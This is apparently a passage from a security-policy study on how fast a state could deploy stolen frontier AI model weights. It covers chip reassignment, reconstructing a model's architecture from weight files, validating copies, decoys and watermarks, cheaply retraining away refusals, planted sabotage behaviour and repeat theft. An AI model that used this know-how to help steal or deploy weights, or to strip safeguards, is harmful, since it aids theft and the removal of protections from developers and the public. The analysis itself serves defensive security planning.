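The calculation also gives a plausible answer for the whole world. At the same rates, 20 million H100-equivalents could run about 800 million agents with the cheaper model, or 40 million with the more expensive one at half speed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents on cheap models, but for the near future, when there will be more chips.

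### Chips that already run other models

The main reply to this view is that a state can reassign chips that are running something else instead of buying new ones for a stolen model. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services were offering DeepSeek V4 within hours of its release, so they almost certainly ran it on chips that were already installed. Once the software is ready, loading a large model onto a machine takes minutes.

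Building 5 at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI judged to be operational by August 2026, added about 40,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The most demanding fleet would need 15,000, less than half of that.

The state might not have to interrupt much work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that 10% to 30% of China's installed AI chips are operating at a given moment. Out of a total of 2 million H100-equivalents, that would leave at least 1.4 million idle. The range is based on conversations and earlier literature, not on a measurement of all the chips, and the paper's author calls the question "quite contested". Some idle chips may be broken, short of power or reserved for busy periods. Still, a fleet of agents could run on a very small fraction of the idle chips.

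Idle chips are also often scattered among many owners. They can still serve the model, because separate copies don't need to communicate with each other and a cluster of 54 or 100 well-connected chips can run its own copy. Thousands of agents could therefore work in dozens of small clusters, although every extra site would make the secret harder to keep.

Chips rented abroad are less suitable for running stolen weights secretly, because the foreign company that controls the data centre might discover them and could switch off the machines. But Chinese companies could move their ordinary work abroad and free chips at home. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

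Reassigning chips is harder for a company acting alone. Transformer reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July because demand for Kimi K3 was close to exceeding its GPU capacity. If Moonshot had also been secretly running a stolen model, it would have had to take chips from paying customers. A state could spread that loss among many companies or order them to accept it.

In the illustrative schedule, the unprepared thief has a tuned model ready on day 34 but waits until day 60 for capacity. If the thief is a state that can reassign the chips within 34 days, it doesn't have to wait. If it can find only a tenth of them by then, it can start with 3,000 agents on day 34 and add the rest later, even if some new servers aren't ready until day 90. In that case, capacity limits how much the thief can do in the first weeks but doesn't delay the start.

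This reply is much weaker if the thief needs a large service from the first day or is a country with few chips to reassign. Such a country could probably still find the 54 chips a small team needs.

### Chips for research as well as agents

Besides the chips that run the agents, AI research needs chips to test the agents' ideas and to train better models. Liang wanted 200,000 Ascend 950s for training, while the most demanding fleet above needs fewer than 20,000 of the somewhat stronger 910C. Training also requires tens of thousands of chips to work together closely, so scattered clusters are much less useful for it.

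This weakens Banerjee's example of a fivefold boost. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for writing code and studying results and five for running experiments. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If the agents also use a fifth of the laboratory's chips, the experiments take 6.25 days instead of five, and the speedup falls to about 1.5 times. Agents might save some of that time by choosing better experiments, but a laboratory already short of chips would probably gain less than the American developer from the same model.

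According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek had in total. A thief could copy the model behind such a system within weeks and still lack the compute to run the research programme at the same scale.

The American fleets are also growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the arithmetic. China has to smuggle or rent these chips, so its disadvantage in running agents is probably greater than the H100-equivalent totals suggest. If an American developer's capacity grew at the world rate, it would more than double in 200 days. A thief who took 200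 days to match the developer's original fleet would then have less than half as many agents as the developer.

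## What a thief lacks if only the weights are taken, and how a copy is checked

A thief who has chips also needs to know which calculations to run on them. People who expect a stolen model to be working within days generally assume that the thief also has the developer's code, or at least knows the model's design, while those who expect a much longer delay tend to assume that the thief has only the weights.

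RAND's researchers have favoured shorter estimates. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's 2024 study, that a frontier model's weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". But they classify harnesses and methods for running models efficiently as algorithmic insights, separate from weights, so a thief who takes only the weights has neither.

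One participant in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guessed that getting a model to work from the file alone would take between "many person-months and millions of person-years". Most of that time would go into reinventing the developer's algorithms. The upper figure can't be right, because a developer with 5,000 employees uses only 50,000 person-years in a decade, and a thief shouldn't need more time to rediscover a design than the developer needed to invent it. The lower figure is more believable. Twenty person-months, for example, is two months' work for ten engineers if they can divide it up.

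The same participant thought it unrealistic that a thief would have only the weights file, because the thief would probably also take important parts of the code. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the thief would have, and only partly about how hard the work is.

### What the file leaves out

| Missing item | What it is for | How a thief could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture settings | Fixing how the weights fit together and what happens between them | Mostly from names and sizes in the file, the rest by trial if the design is familiar |
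| Tokenizer | Turning text into numbered tokens and back | From a published copy or an earlier model, since the sizes give only the number of tokens |
| Conversation format | Marking where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins | From documentation or by trial |
| Sampling settings | Controlling how randomly the model picks tokens | By trial |
| Tool conventions | Letting the model request a search or run a program | Partly from documentation and from what the model writes |
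| Harness | Letting the model work as an agent | By adapting or writing another one |

A weights file is a list of tensors, or tables of numbers, and most formats record each tensor's name and size. If the first tensor has 200,000 rows and 16,384 columns, an engineer can infer that the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each one with 16,384 numbers. If the names run from layer 0 to layer 99, the model has 100 layers. If each layer contains 256 matching sets of tensors, the model is probably a mixture of experts.

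Some settings can't be worked out from the tensor sizes. The attention part of each layer divides its work among several "heads", and 128 heads of 128 numbers fill a tensor of the same size as 64 heads of 256. The sizes show how many experts a model has, but not how many it uses for each token.

Engineers can often find these settings by trying each plausible value and seeing which produces the most sensible text. Suppose five settings are unknown and each has four plausible values. If the engineers can test each setting separately, they need at most 20 trials. If the model writes nonsense until all five are right, they may need to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which takes about 17 hours at one minute each.

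This works only if the right value is among those the engineers think of trying. If the model contains an unpublished operation, they may be able to see that something unfamiliar is there without knowing what it does. Estimates of many months are most plausible in this case. Even published designs can be hard to get working. The participant who gave the person-month estimate said that Google's Gemma model took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, although engineers had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

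Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that language models are surprisingly resilient, so a model might still work with the wrong activation function (a simple calculation that each layer applies to its numbers). The thief could then end up with a copy that is slightly worse than the original and no obvious sign of why.

The weights also contain little of what the developer knows about training. Banerjee expects them to reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. A thief doesn't need the training methods to run a finished model, so the guess of millions of person-years may have included some unnecessary work. The methods do matter for building the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every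 eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### Mixtral's first weekend

The closest public test of having only the weights began on Friday 8 December 2023, when Mistral released its Mixtral model without any code to run it. The company posted a link to an 87 GB download "with no additional context", as Willison wrote in *Mixtral of experts*.

Engineers at Fireworks AI, which runs models for customers, worked out the structure from the names in the file. The company's *Mixtral 8x7B on Fireworks* (2023) says they had working code four hours after the release and were offering the model to customers that evening. The released version wasn't trained for conversation, so on Saturday they added their own chat version. After Mistral's official chat version came out on Monday, they switched to it.

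This is the company's own account, and the company had a commercial reason to advertise its speed. But DiscoResearch, which released another early unofficial version, *mixtral-7b-8expert*, credits code by the developer whose announcement Fireworks links to, so the basic claim is probably true.

Mixtral was also an easy case. It was a mixture of experts, a technique engineers already knew, with eight experts in each layer and two active for each token. Fireworks doesn't say whether the download included a tokenizer. The engineers could hardly have produced readable text the same day without one, so they either found it in the download or reused the one from Mistral's previous model. A thief with an unfamiliar model and no tokenizer would have a harder time.

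Outsiders could run Mixtral after four hours, but they needed about three days and the developer's help before they could trust their measurements of how good it was. According to the newsletter Interconnects, people struggled to evaluate the model fairly until official code for running it became available on Monday. Its size was also unclear. Interconnects put it at about 52 billion parameters, but an 87 GB file with 2 bytes per parameter holds only 44 to 47 billion, depending on the definition of a gigabyte.

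### Checking the copy, from file size to long tasks

A thief can check a copy in stages, starting with the cheapest tests.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing or cut-off pieces | A complete copy of the wrong model | Under an hour for 10 TB |
| Matching sizes | Missing tensors, or pieces of different models | Damaged numbers | Minutes to hours |
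| Sensible text loss | Scrambled weights, the wrong tokenizer or a serious mistake about the design | A weaker or older model | Minutes, once the model runs |
| Benchmark scores | Moderate damage, or a much weaker checkpoint | Errors that build up over many steps | Minutes to a day |
| Long agent tasks | Those errors, and problems with tools | Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances | Days to weeks |

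The first test consists mostly of reading the file, which takes 33 minutes for 10 TB at 5 GB per second. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal a single wrong byte, but only if the thief also has the developer's value to compare it with. The next test checks that the tensors fit together and that their sizes add up to the file's size.

Text loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary writing. For a text of N tokens, it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

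loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that guessed evenly among 200,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2. Brown and colleagues measured 2.55 for the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a standard collection of web text, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 8%. A thief who measured a loss near 12 would know that something was badly wrong, but not whether the fault was in the file or in the code.

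A good loss isn't enough to show that a copy works, though. After heavy compression, the same Qwen2 model had a loss of 3.22, slightly better than the 3.28 of the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter version, but it did worse on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A thief who checked only the loss might have thought the damaged model was better.

Benchmarks run quickly on a working system. Detecting a fault that lowers the score by 0.72 percentage points takes about 14,000 questions, according to the earlier calculation. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers come to 14 million tokens. The 54-chip cluster in the small-team example could generate them in under ten minutes at the cheaper model's speed, and within a day even if it ran 100 times slower. Models that reason at length before answering would take several times longer. A low score could also come from a mistake in moving the model to different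 chips, so the thief can't immediately conclude that the file is faulty.

Long agent tasks take more time, but the thief doesn't need thousands of them. Suppose the developer reports that the model completes 50% of a set of tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 5 percentage points

A shortfall of ten points would then be fairly convincing. If each task takes a million tokens, 100 agents running in parallel would finish in about 14 hours at the slower of the two speeds Huawei measured, plus time spent waiting for tools. Tasks that involve real experiments could take weeks.

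The result also depends on the harness. A thief whose agents complete 40% of the tasks may have a damaged model, or a good model with a worse harness than the developer's. The thief could check which by running a public model in the same harness and comparing its score with the published one.

The illustrative schedule allows two days for integrity validation, which is reasonable for the first four tests if the design is familiar. But only the first two can be finished before the model runs. The others need a running model, even a slow one, so some of the checking has to wait for the porting work. The agent tasks can overlap with tuning or even with the first real use.

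### Why an unreleased model is harder to check

Mixtral's first weekend also gives an idea of what testing a model without published results is like. The Decoder's *Mixtral* noted that there were no benchmarks, blog posts or articles about it yet. DiscoResearch's version scored 71.7% on MMLU and 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those scores were far too high for a badly broken model, but nobody could tell from them whether a correct copy would have scored two points more. On Monday, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) claimed that the model beat Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks, which gave outsiders a comparison for their own results.

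If a developer uses a model only internally, a thief has no public service to compare the copy with, and the developer may have changed the tokenizer or conversation format since its last release. The stolen file might also be a checkpoint from the middle of training. If the copy scores lower than expected, the thief has to work out whether it is damaged, badly set up, unfinished or not as good as hoped.

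The thief can use the developer's last public model as a minimum standard. If the copy clearly beats it on a range of tests, the copy is worth using, even if a small fault remains. This may be enough for a specialist team. For example, a team looking for security holes can check whether the copy finds holes that public models miss, without knowing what the original model scored on benchmarks. A laboratory planning to hand months of research to thousands of agents has more reason to keep checking for faults.

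Internal documents could answer many of these questions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic had accidentally made close to 3,000 files public, including a draft blog post about Mythos before its launch. The draft described a model larger and more capable than Opus, then the company's top tier. A similar document with test results would give a thief the scores a working copy should reach.

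### Decoys, planted behaviour and watermarks

A developer could make a thief less certain of having the right model, for example by storing decoys, files that look like the latest model but aren't. A decoy full of random numbers would fail the text-loss test within minutes. An older model of the same size would go undetected for longer, perhaps until the thief saw its benchmark scores.

Checking a decoy takes the thief a day or two, but copying it can take far longer. At the 1.3 MB per second implied by *AI 2027*, a 10 TB file takes 90 days to copy. If the developer keeps one real model and three decoys, a thief who picks among them at random will on average copy 1.5 decoys before the real model, which wastes 135 days. Over a connection fast enough to copy the file in two hours, the same decoys waste only three hours of copying. Decoys are therefore most useful to a developer that already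 has a strict egress limit.

The 135-day figure is optimistic from the developer's point of view. The developer's servers have to load the right file, and its staff have to know which one that is, so a thief with good inside information might avoid the decoys entirely. But a developer that used decoys would have no reason to announce it, so even a thief who had never encountered one would have to allow for the possibility.

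Planted behaviour is harder to rule out. In principle, a developer could train a model to give subtly wrong answers in circumstances that arise only outside the developer's own systems. A stolen copy would pass every test that didn't recreate those circumstances. A cautious state laboratory that suspected this might spend weeks retraining the model, or use it only for work that people can check. A less cautious one might start using it at once, so the delay depends largely on how worried the thief is. The developer also takes a risk, because the model could give wrong answers to paying customers.

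The secret phrase Banerjee suggested for recognising a stolen model is a harmless form of planted behaviour and wouldn't slow the thief's engineers.

A forensic watermark, a message hidden in the weights, also identifies a stolen model without delaying its use. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to weights scattered through one layer to encode a 128-bit message, which could record when and where a particular copy was stored. Calculating the changes took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator. Further training on 1.2 million tokens corrupted less than 3% of the raw bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

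The experiment was a fairly gentle test. Brown and colleagues didn't try to remove the watermark, and their repair training for the smaller compressed model used about 800 times as many tokens as this experiment. A developer also needs to see the weights to read the message, so the watermark doesn't help while the thief keeps the file private. If the file surfaced, the message could show which data centre the file came from and help the developer prevent another theft.

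### Whether the thief would also have the code

Anyone who can reach the weights probably has a good chance of getting the code, because a server that runs the model also needs the architecture settings, tokenizer and inference software. Banerjee and several participants in the online discussion made a similar point, though none offered evidence from an actual theft.

The code is also far easier to move than the weights. The 1 KB of algorithmic secrets that Dean compared with 2 TB of weights is about 170 words of English. He estimated that around 1,000 employees at the leading American developer had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He assumed that a rival state had compromised 0.5% of these employees, or 5 people, at first, and would have compromised 1% of about 2,000, or 20 people, in 2026. The percentages are guesses, loosely based on the number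 of spies in the Manhattan Project, but even one such person might be able to tell a thief how an unfamiliar part of the model works.

One employee can take a lot of technical material. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that lets thousands of chips train and serve large models. As plain text, 2,000 pages would be about 6 MB and would transfer in about five seconds even at 1.3 MB per second.

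A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the verdict in August. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that the judge overturned the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had failed to prove one point, that Ding was aware China's government stood to gain from what he did. The judge let the other seven convictions, for stealing trade secrets, stand and sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

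Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the Department of Justice describes only plans to build it. Documents about Google's systems would be most useful to someone building similar hardware at a similar scale. A team with 54 Huawei chips would have little use for most of them, and they wouldn't supply the settings of a particular model.

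The leak of Claude Code's source is better evidence about harnesses. VentureBeat's *Claude Code’s source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that the file that exposed it was only 59.8 MB and that thousands of developers were studying copies within hours. Nolan adds that an earlier version had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. A thief who stole Claude's weights could therefore start from a harness that Anthropic built for Claude, although newer models might need changes to it. A security researcher told Nolan that the code could also help sophisticated attackers understand the architecture of Anthropic's models, but that is more speculative, since the leaked software was the tool around the model.

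Developers could separate these materials more strictly. The main principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security framework is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person or system can reach. But they accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights against leading state services while protecting its algorithmic insights only against much weaker attackers. A state that could steal the weights from such a company could probably get the code more easily.

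Having only the weights is more likely to be a problem for someone who didn't carry out the theft. Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell a model to another state for $100 million or more, though he doubts it would be worth that much. The buyer would have only what the thief had taken and might not be able to go back for a missing tokenizer. A thief who copies a backup, or an insider who leaves with a single drive, could have the same problem.

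For a state that planned the theft, missing code probably adds nothing to the delay, or a few days if the design is close to a published one. The Mixtral case suggests that getting text out of the model falls at the shorter end of that range, and that trusting it takes about three days. If the design is new and the thief has only the file, the work could add months to the illustrative schedule, because the engineers can't finish porting a model they don't yet understand.

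## How much retraining and testing a stolen model needs before use

Even if a stolen model runs correctly, it may refuse the work the thief wants, handle their software or language badly, or make mistakes they can't accept. The thief might therefore want to retrain it and test whether they can trust it.

Removing refusals takes very little work compared with training a model, so it hardly delays use. Making the model reliable can take anything from a few days of work to a large training project. The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

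### Finished models and early checkpoints

Developers train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions and hold conversations, and then, with reinforcement learning, to reason and use tools over long tasks. Each stage changes the weights, so a thief who takes a finished model also gets the developer's tuning. An early checkpoint may lack the later training, as the leaked LLaMA did.

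Outsiders taught LLaMA to follow instructions within ten days, but skill at long agent tasks takes much more training. It can also change drastically during reinforcement learning, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as the reason Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ignored agent benchmarks when it chose an open model to build on. A thief who tested an unfinished checkpoint on long tasks therefore couldn't easily tell how good the finished model would have been.

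### How long companies took to adapt other firms' models

There is no public record of a state retraining a stolen model. The closest evidence comes from companies that lawfully adapted other developers' open models.

| Adapted model | Base model and release date | Release of the adapted model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 18 February 2025 | 29 days |
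| Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 87 days |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 51 days |

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had taught it to avoid, and released the result as R1 1776. The work covered about 300 topics and 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. On the model's information page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using both people and language models as judges, and that the new model reasoned as well as the original.

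Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the information page for a competing model, reports that Perplexity's R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a set of school maths problems in Chinese. Perplexity's own benchmark results could still be right if none of those benchmarks tested maths in Chinese. A Chinese laboratory would want to check for this kind of damage, because tuning a model for one purpose can weaken it in a language the engineers didn't test.

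The other problem turned out to lie outside the weights, as with LLaMA's default settings, so the retraining had not caused it. A volunteer tester, sszymczyk, reported in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1* that the new model did worse than R1 on hard logic puzzles. Perplexity then corrected a fault in the service through which customers used the model. By about 4 March, two weeks after the release, the tester had rerun the puzzles and found almost no difference between the two models.

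**MAI-DS-R1.** Microsoft also wanted R1 to answer censored questions, but it wanted the model to refuse more harmful requests too. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe training it on about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 examples on safety. They then collected 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. The new model answered 99.3% of them, 2.2 times as many as R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. (The information page says the model "blocked" 99.3%, which must be a slip.)

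The new model complied with 320 test requests for harmful or copyrighted material less than half as often as R1 did. For example, it refused to write a script for a romance scam, while R1 had written one and presented it as an educational exercise. Microsoft found no loss of reasoning ability. The new model was publicly available by 17 April, according to GitHub (2025).

Cursor did much more extensive retraining to build Composer 2, which it launched in March (SiliconANGLE, *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model*, 2026). It started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters*, 2026). Cursor trained the model further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of its own product.

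A Cursor executive quoted in VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. He had a reason to emphasise Cursor's share, because the company was being criticised at the time for not having mentioned Kimi. But even half the computing he attributed to Cursor would be a very large project to finish in 51 days.

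On CursorBench, a set of tasks Cursor drew from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Cursor trained Composer 2 for this kind of work and also wrote the test, so the gain on other work is probably smaller.

### How much an unfamiliar harness matters

A thief's harness will probably differ from the developer's, unless the thief has a copy of the original. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives some idea of how much a different harness lowers performance, because it compares models' scores in Cursor's harness with the scores their developers reported. The table shows results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test in which models try to fix problems in real software.

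| Model | In Cursor's harness | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5, another Chinese open model | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Composer 2 | 73.7% | – |

The two Chinese models lost 6 to 8 points in Cursor's harness, compared with about 2 for the two Claude models. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, since Cursor's engineers added only a one-line request to each problem. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, GLM-5 scored 3.4 points higher in Cursor's harness than its developer had reported.

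After Cursor's training, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On that test, the training did little more than offset the drop from changing the harness. On Terminal-Bench, however, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, almost 11 points above Moonshot's figure.

If a stolen frontier model behaved like the Claude models here, it would be useful in the thief's harness from the first day. The engineers could improve the harness and prompts while people were using the model. Language should also be a small problem, because the leading American models handle Chinese well.

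Retraining can also cause new faults. During reinforcement learning, Cursor's model began to write long passages of reasoning in its code comments, or to use the command line for everything instead of its other tools. The engineers had to notice these habits and add penalties to discourage them. A thief who retrains a good model therefore has to test it again, and might do better to use it without retraining.

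### Why the intervals are only a rough guide

The work could take less than 29, 51 or 87 days, because none of the companies was necessarily working as fast as it could and each had to decide that the project was worthwhile. Microsoft's project is the clearest example. In a summary of the model's training data, Microsoft (2025) says it first used the data for training in March, so at least 40 of the 87 days had passed before training began. That left between 17 and 47 days for training, testing and release.

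Computing power was probably not what held Microsoft up. Suppose each of its 460,000 examples was 2,000 tokens long and the model went through them once. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so the rule of six calculations per parameter for each token gives:

6 × 37 billion × 460,000 × 2,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ calculations

At 400 trillion useful calculations per second, the training would take one H100 about 140 hours, or 100 of them less than an hour and a half. Real training is less efficient, and engineers usually run it several times, but it would still take only a few days. Collecting good examples, deciding what the model should do and judging the results probably took most of the time.

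The intervals can also understate the work, because some of it came before the base model's release. Cursor already had its harness, its benchmark and a training system from earlier versions of Composer. A thief with nothing prepared would need longer than 51 days to do the same work.

The companies also had help that a thief would lack. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Fireworks AI hosted Cursor's reinforcement learning and inference under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's own engineers ran the training across data centres in three regions and used hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers for practice tasks. A secret project could hardly rent all of this from an American company.

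Tuning also has no obvious end point. On 18 May, 60 days after Composer 2, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi weights. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that by then Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total computing. A company with competitors will keep improving a model as long as that is profitable. The release date of an adapted model shows when the company thought it was good enough to sell, which may be long after it was good enough to use.

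The illustrative schedule allows 14 days for tuning, which is plausible if the change is modest and the team has already collected its examples. If tuning took 29 days, as it did for R1 1776, the prepared thief would finish on day 45 instead of day 30. If it took as long as it did for Composer 2, the prepared thief would finish on day 67. The unprepared thief has to wait until day 60 for computing capacity, so tuning would delay that thief only if it took more than 40 days.

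### Whether the thief has to wait

This step is arguably optional, because a thief can use a finished model as it is while retraining a copy. In the illustrative schedule, the prepared thief has a working model on day 16, so a specialist team willing to use it untuned would start two weeks earlier.

The case for using a stolen model without retraining is strongest when people can easily check its work. A team looking for security holes can test whether each suspected hole is real. If only one in ten is, the team loses some time on the other nine but still finds a hole it might otherwise have missed. Translators and analysts can check important passages in the same way. For these uses, an unreliable model is much better than none, so a user in a hurry can start without any tuning.

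The opposing argument is that any sensible user would test a rival's model before depending on it. The thief doesn't know everything the developer trained the model to do, and the developer could have planted harmful behaviour. A military staff or research laboratory that gives the model control of important systems could lose more from one bad decision by the model than it gains by starting a month earlier.

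The behaviour of American companies only partly supports this argument. Microsoft did test R1 before offering it to customers, with what China Daily (2025) quotes as "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". (Red teaming means trying to provoke a system into behaving badly.) But the model was on Microsoft's Azure cloud service by 29 January, according to the company's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), so the tests took at most nine days. Some doubts also remained after the tests. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, the catalogue page for a later version, warns that Microsoft and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned", meaning less well trained to behave as its users want.

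Within two months, Cursor likewise put a Chinese model underneath a product with more than a million daily users. Distrust of a foreign developer didn't stop either company. But thousands of outsiders were using the same open weights and would probably have reported serious problems, whereas a thief has to find them alone.

Even after retraining R1, Microsoft advises against using it for medical or legal advice, for systems where a failure could injure people, or for important financial and security decisions, citing a lack of reliability as one reason. A state could likewise give a stolen model low-risk jobs at first and more responsibility as results come in. Testing would then limit what the model is allowed to do in the first weeks, but it wouldn't delay the model's first use.

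### How long it takes to establish trust

For a user who does want strong evidence first, the testing time depends mainly on how rare a failure has to be. Here a failure means something serious, such as destroying data or reporting an experiment that never took place, and not just an unfinished task. If a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

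n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The table assumes no failures, 100 agents working in parallel and 14 hours per task, as in the earlier example of million-token tasks.

| Highest acceptable rate of serious failures | Tasks needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 17.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 175 days |

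A fleet of 30,000 agents could finish even the last row in 14 hours, so a thief with plenty of chips can avoid much of this delay. People still have to check the results, and at ten minutes each, 3,000 tasks would take ten people just over a week. If they find a failure, the engineers may have to correct the model and start again.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. A model that behaves well on 3,000 programming tasks could still fail when it plans a military supply route. A research laboratory has an advantage over an army because it can test the model on the kind of work it wants to automate. It can also repeat an important experiment before relying on the result. Two to three weeks of testing seems realistic for a laboratory, while an army that wants a very low failure rate in varied conditions might reasonably take months.

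### What a public service in China would add

A service open to the Chinese public also has to meet the government's content rules. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that use AI without offering it to the public in China, so an intelligence service, or a laboratory running copies of the model only for internal research, would not have to file.

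A Chinese provider would have to make an American model refuse many questions it would otherwise answer, which is the opposite of Perplexity's work. Microsoft's project suggests that adding refusals takes the same kind of effort as removing them and doesn't fully work, since its model still complied with some of the harmful requests. A provider can also put a separate filter in front of the model, which needs no retraining. If the content work took as long as it did for R1 1776, the model would be ready for the public on day 45.

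The measures give no timetable for the official review, but they don't always delay a new model. Alibaba and Tencent offered DeepSeek V4 within hours of its release, though they were adding a well-known domestic model to existing services. A stolen model would be harder to offer because the measures require providers to use base models from lawful sources. A company using stolen weights would have to deceive the regulator or get its agreement.

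The company would also find it hard to hide where the model came from. A customer discovered within hours that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi, whose weights Cursor had obtained legally, because Cursor's software revealed the model's internal name. A state that wanted a public service anyway could waive the review. If the review instead took four months after the content work, the service would open on day 165. With China about 200 days behind, that would be only about five weeks before Chinese laboratories could have offered something similar without a theft.

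## Which steps must be repeated when copying is continuous

The schedules so far cover a single theft. A persistent copier, meaning a rival with lasting access who takes each new version, has much less work to do after the first theft. The first-copy delay is the time from the first theft to use, including all the one-off preparation. The repeat-copy delay is the time from a later theft to use, with that preparation already done.

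Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that thieves can deploy stolen weights "immediately", whereas stolen trade secrets often need a lot more work (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). His claim is closer to the truth for the fifth copy of a frontier model than for the first, where "immediately" is too strong because the thief may have to port the model to unfamiliar chips.

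### What carries over to the next copy

The table extends the illustrative schedule to a later version with the same architecture.

| Step | Days of work, first copy | Days of work, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 10 | 10 |
| Integrity validation | 2 | 2 |
| Porting | 20 | 1 |
| Safety and reliability tuning | 14 | 2 |
| Assembling capacity to serve at scale | 60 | 0 |
| Tuned model running at scale | day 60 | day 14 |

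The file arrives on day 10 and passes its checks on day 11. The engineers load it into their existing software by day 12, and the tuned version is ready on day 14.

Each version is a new file of roughly the same size, so copying it takes about as long as copying the previous one. The thief also has to check each file, but can reuse the tests and compare the results with those from the previous version.

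Most of the porting work does not have to be repeated. Kernels and the layout across chips depend on the model's architecture, so they still work when only the weights change. Converting the weights to another number format does have to be repeated. When Huawei's engineers converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers, they chose scaling factors to suit its particular weights, so a new version would need new factors. Once engineers have written the program, it can calculate these with little help.

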